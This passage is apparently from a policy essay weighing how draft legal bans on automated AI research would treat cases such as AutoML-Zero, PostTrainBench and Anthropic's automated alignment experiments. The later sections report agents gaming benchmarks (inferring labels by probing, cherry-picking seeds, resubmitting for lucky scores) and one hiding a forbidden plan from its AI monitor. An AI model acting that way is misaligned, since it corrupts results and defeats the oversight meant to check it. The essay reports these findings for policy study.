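AutoML-Zero is the hardest case. The exemption list doesn't include evolving whole learning algorithms, so the search is illegal if a court counts an evolutionary program as an AI system. Under the found-systems rule, running the search is legal because people wrote the search program. But the algorithm it discovers is a product of optimisation, so training a network with that algorithm means using one found system to build another. A researcher could legally discover the algorithm but not use it, unless perhaps she read it and typed out her own version. The autonomy and openness tests prohibit the search itself, because the software writes programs that no person specified. The algorithm was only slightly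 better than a simple network at telling pairs of small photographs apart, so restricting it would have done little to protect the public.

The found-systems rule may not cover AlphaEvolve, because the kernel that Gemini partly rewrote is an ordinary program, not a found system, and a 1% saving may not be considerable help to the next Gemini. Under the autonomy test, the answer depends on what counts as a "material stage", since nobody approved each program that AlphaEvolve tried, but Google's engineers could examine the winning program before they used it. The recursive gain test would permit AlphaEvolve until someone had reason to expect a gain above 10%, and a company can't easily predict what an evolutionary search will find.

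The exemption list fails for research agents because researchers already class an agent that rewrites training code as a method of hyperparameter optimisation, and a company could credibly repeat that description in court. Nobody can apply the recursive gain test until someone estimates how much sooner the next model will arrive.

The openness test gets only one case in the table wrong, but its main drawback isn't in the table. The test also bans agents from trying fixes for a crashed training run. Few people automated that kind of repair in 2020, but agents now do it constantly.

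### Old words, new practice

The wording of an exemption can stay the same while the techniques it covers change. In 2012, "hyperparameter optimisation" could describe a loop that tried random settings. Fortune (2026) describes an agent that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left to improve the training of a small language model. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster. The same changes sped up the training of a larger but still fairly small model by 11%. A company could call both the loop and the agent hyperparameter optimisation, much as plant breeders could call gene editing mutagenesis.

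An autonomy test covers more and more work over time, even though its meaning stays the same. At Anthropic, a ban passed in February 2026 would have affected almost nothing at first and about a quarter of the company's research by August, if Claude led that work without a person's approval before each material stage. Supporters of a ban might reply that the law was meant to cover more work as the conduct they feared became common. That is a fair answer for frontier research, but the test also covers small, routine jobs.

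One such job is post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can do it alone. Each agent received a small base model, a benchmark to improve on, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours, but no starter code, data or settings. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 tasks, covering mathematics, programming, science, health advice, creative writing and function calling, in which a model must issue a correct command to another program. The rules forbade agents to train on the test questions or hand in a different model, and an AI judge checked for cheating.

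In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model's programming ability. It found a public data set, wrote a filter to remove test questions, and began training on 203,178 examples. The training timed out after almost six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, doubled the batch size, repaired a missing file and trained again. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and the agent's API calls cost $4.62. In 2012 an engineer would have made most of these choices herself and called some of them tuning. The autonomy test allows her to change the batch size or set a range for a tuner, but it bans her from telling an agent to do the whole task overnight.

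A drafter could soften this by exempting small models. The test would keep its meaning, and the exemption would need a size limit that someone updates as small models become more capable.

### A threshold that moves with its baseline

A threshold defined relative to a past year's pace has the opposite weakness, because its practical meaning changes even if its wording and the work stay the same. PostTrainBench can illustrate this because it comes closer than most tests to measuring how well AI improves AI.

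The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5% before training, and their developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. Showing the base models a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%, which makes the agent's lead over them less impressive. The agents did best when only one narrow skill was tested. One of them brought a Google model to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which Google had trained to do many other things as well.

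Scores then rose quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025, and *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives 41.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Suppose a law banned any agent that scored more than twice as high as the best agent at the last review. With the September score as the baseline, the limit would be 19.8%, and Opus 4.6 would be illegal. If the regulator then raised the baseline to 23.2%, the limit would rise to 46.4%, and Fable 5 would be legal even though it is much better at training models than Opus 4.6. Once the baseline reached 50%, no agent could break the law, because scores cannot exceed 100%. If the regulator never raised the baseline, the limit would stay at 19.8%, and the law would soon ban every agent worth using.

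The 10% limit on recursive gain also loosens over time unless the law specifies the baseline for measuring that gain. Suppose people alone need 12 months to develop a model. Agents cut this to 9 months in the first year and 8.25 months in the second. The second year's development time is 8% shorter than the first year's, which is legal, but 31% shorter than people would need alone.

A benchmark score also depends on more than the model. Clark reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% by itself and 44.7% inside Locus, software from the startup Intology that organises a model's research. A regulator that tested only the model would have missed the 10.6-point gain. Intology also built a variant of the benchmark, PostTrainBench+, without the limit of one chip and ten hours. Locus scored 51.6% on it, above the human baseline, but used more than 4,000 hours of chip time. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.3%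 on PostTrainBench+.

These averages hide large differences between skills. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol trained one base model, Qwen3-4B, to an average of 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the developer's version. GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored 93.5% on function calling, against 84% for the developer's, but only 13.6% on creative writing, against 49.2%. A threshold on the average would not distinguish an agent that excels at training one skill from an agent that is moderately good at training all of them, though only the second can produce a good general assistant.

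Some researchers are now training models to be better at this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate large numbers of post-training tasks, so that developers can record agents solving them and train a model on the records. The skill then becomes part of the model's weights instead of staying in software like Locus. This is close to literal recursive gain, because the model gets better at improving models. The 10% limit would still permit it until somebody expected it to make a frontier model arrive sooner.

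### AI agents that do safety research

The newest hard case is AI agents running research on how to make AI safer, as they did in two projects at Anthropic. Many supporters of a ban would like to see more of this work.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, (*s* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*), where *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy after training on those labels, and *c* is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If *w* is 60% and *c* is 80%, a strong model that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

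The models were small, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. This is the 97% that Fist and colleagues cite, and it means that the agents closed 97% of the gap, not that performance rose by 97%. Each agent had an isolated workspace, but they shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from, which worked better than giving them none. The agents did worse when they were given a fixed sequence of steps.

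The comparison with people favors the agents, because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so partly fit their methods to the test. Some agents changed a single answer and checked whether the score went up to work out the correct label, or tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next. On the programming task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

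The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which could easily have been noise.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, targeted ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

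Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the new model had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those results. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only the easy parts. The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents to test whether the improvement was real. The top method beat the original model on that benchmark for all ten faults, and the improvements held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

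For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. But the researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

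Chen and colleagues checked records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, the agent copied a benchmark's format into the training data or hid a forbidden plan from the AI monitor that approved its code. None of the 39 was among the methods they reported as best.

A last experiment comes much closer to the feedback loop. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent training methods. It tested more than 50 data sets in about 60 hours. The best, with around 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after the full process, scored 72%. The audit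 covers only the ten faults, so the two models may differ more in other ways.

### Which wordings forbid the safety work

Four of the five wordings forbid the ten main experiments by Chen and colleagues. The recursive gain test permits them because none of the small models was a step towards the next frontier model. The exemption list doesn't cover the methods the agents mostly used. On power seeking, for instance, 95% of the methods trained the model to prefer one of two answers, which isn't tuning, architecture search or augmentation. The found-systems rule applies because one trained model gave considerable help in building another. The openness test applies because every candidate was a complete training program.

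The autonomy test applies because Opus 4.8 chose the methods and a monitor, also running Opus 4.8, approved the code. Chen and colleagues had a person supply the first idea in 30 runs, and the agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. A rule that let laboratories comply by starting from a human idea would therefore be easy to meet and would change very little.

Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is nearer to what supporters of a ban fear, so the verdicts on it look odd. The openness test arguably permits it, because the candidates were sets of training data and not programs. A company might also persuade a court that producing such data is augmentation, which the exemption list allows. The recursive gain test permits the small experiments but could ban this work if Anthropic expected it to replace enough of the usual alignment training to bring the release forward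 by more than 10%.

ControlAI's draft contains no exemption for safety research. An experiment on whether agents can automate alignment research fits the draft's definition of automated AI research better than many commercial projects do. Someone charged with intentionally facilitating superintelligence also cannot defend the work as "an adjunct to research for other purposes". In a recklessness case, a court must consider any extra precautions the defendant took, but not those meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence instead of preventing one, a category that includes much alignment research. ControlAI would presumably say that this is deliberate, since it wants nobody to build superintelligence.

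### Keeping a safety exemption narrow

A legislature that wanted to protect this research could exempt work "for the purpose of making AI safer", but the same work often makes AI more useful. A model that predicts people's preferences better, like the one Wen and colleagues' agents trained, is also a better reward model for the next chatbot. A model that invents fewer facts is safer and also sells better. A company could therefore truthfully claim a safety purpose for much of its research.

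The software doesn't separate the two purposes either. Agents in PostTrainBench and in Chen and colleagues' experiments had nearly the same assignment, which was to take a model, a chip and a time limit and raise a score. If a company replaces the deception benchmarks with programming benchmarks, its safety researchers become capability researchers by the next morning. An exemption is therefore easier to police if it depends on the score. This clause is an illustration and comes from no bill:

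> The prohibition does not apply to automated research on a model with fewer than 10 billion weights if both every score the software optimises is on the Agency's list of safety tests and the trained model is no better than the original on the Agency's capability tests.

An inspector can check most of this, because the scores are in a file that the company can lock before the search starts, and the model's size is on record. The ten main experiments would qualify on size and objectives. Chen and colleagues' further runs on models with 32 and 72 billion weights would need permission, as would any work on Claude.

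In their capability test, Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, but they set no limit on improvement, so a regulator would have to add one. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the original model gets 60% right, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%. If a model fails only when its own interval lies entirely above that one, a rise to 65% passes. If the regulator compares every model with the one before, four projects in a row could lawfully take the model from 60% to 80% in steps of five points. "Original model" should therefore mean the model as it was before the first project.

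A strict limit on gains would also block some good safety work. For example, training a model to express uncertainty instead of guessing may well raise its score on a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers. The three tests that Chen and colleagues used wouldn't show whether a model had become better at writing research code, which matters most for the feedback loop, so a regulator would need to test for that separately.

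Even if the trained model is harmless, the method may be valuable elsewhere. An agent in an exempt project could find a better way to learn from unreliable labels, and the company could use it in its next frontier model. The law could require permission for that second use, as MIRI's whitelist would for large training runs. The half-point gain on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that such methods don't always carry over to larger models. That somewhat reduces the risk of exempt research improving frontier models, but it also means that safety research confined to small models may be less useful for large ones.

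The clause doesn't exempt research that no test can score, such as judging whether an argument for a model's safety is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks can't be scored this way. The main risk it describes is that agents, even without sabotaging anything, could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leading developers to trust a model they shouldn't. Chen and colleagues chose faults with existing benchmarks partly because they consider such work comparatively safe to automate. An exemption limited to scored tasks would leave at least the choice of methods for other research to people, and the argument about unnoticed errors supports that limit.

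Relying on scores is also risky, because the agents often tried to raise them by other means. The regulator should keep some tests hidden and out of the agents' reach, as Chen and colleagues did with their extra benchmark. It would also have to replace these tests periodically, because a company that runs hundreds of projects will gradually learn how to score well on them.

The size limit probably does more than any other part of the exemption to keep capability research out, but it also has the biggest drawback, because it excludes the models whose faults could do the most harm. A regulator could license larger projects one at a time. For a project like Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8, the regulator would have to decide whether a cheaper way to align a frontier model is worth having if the same method lets the company finish that model sooner.
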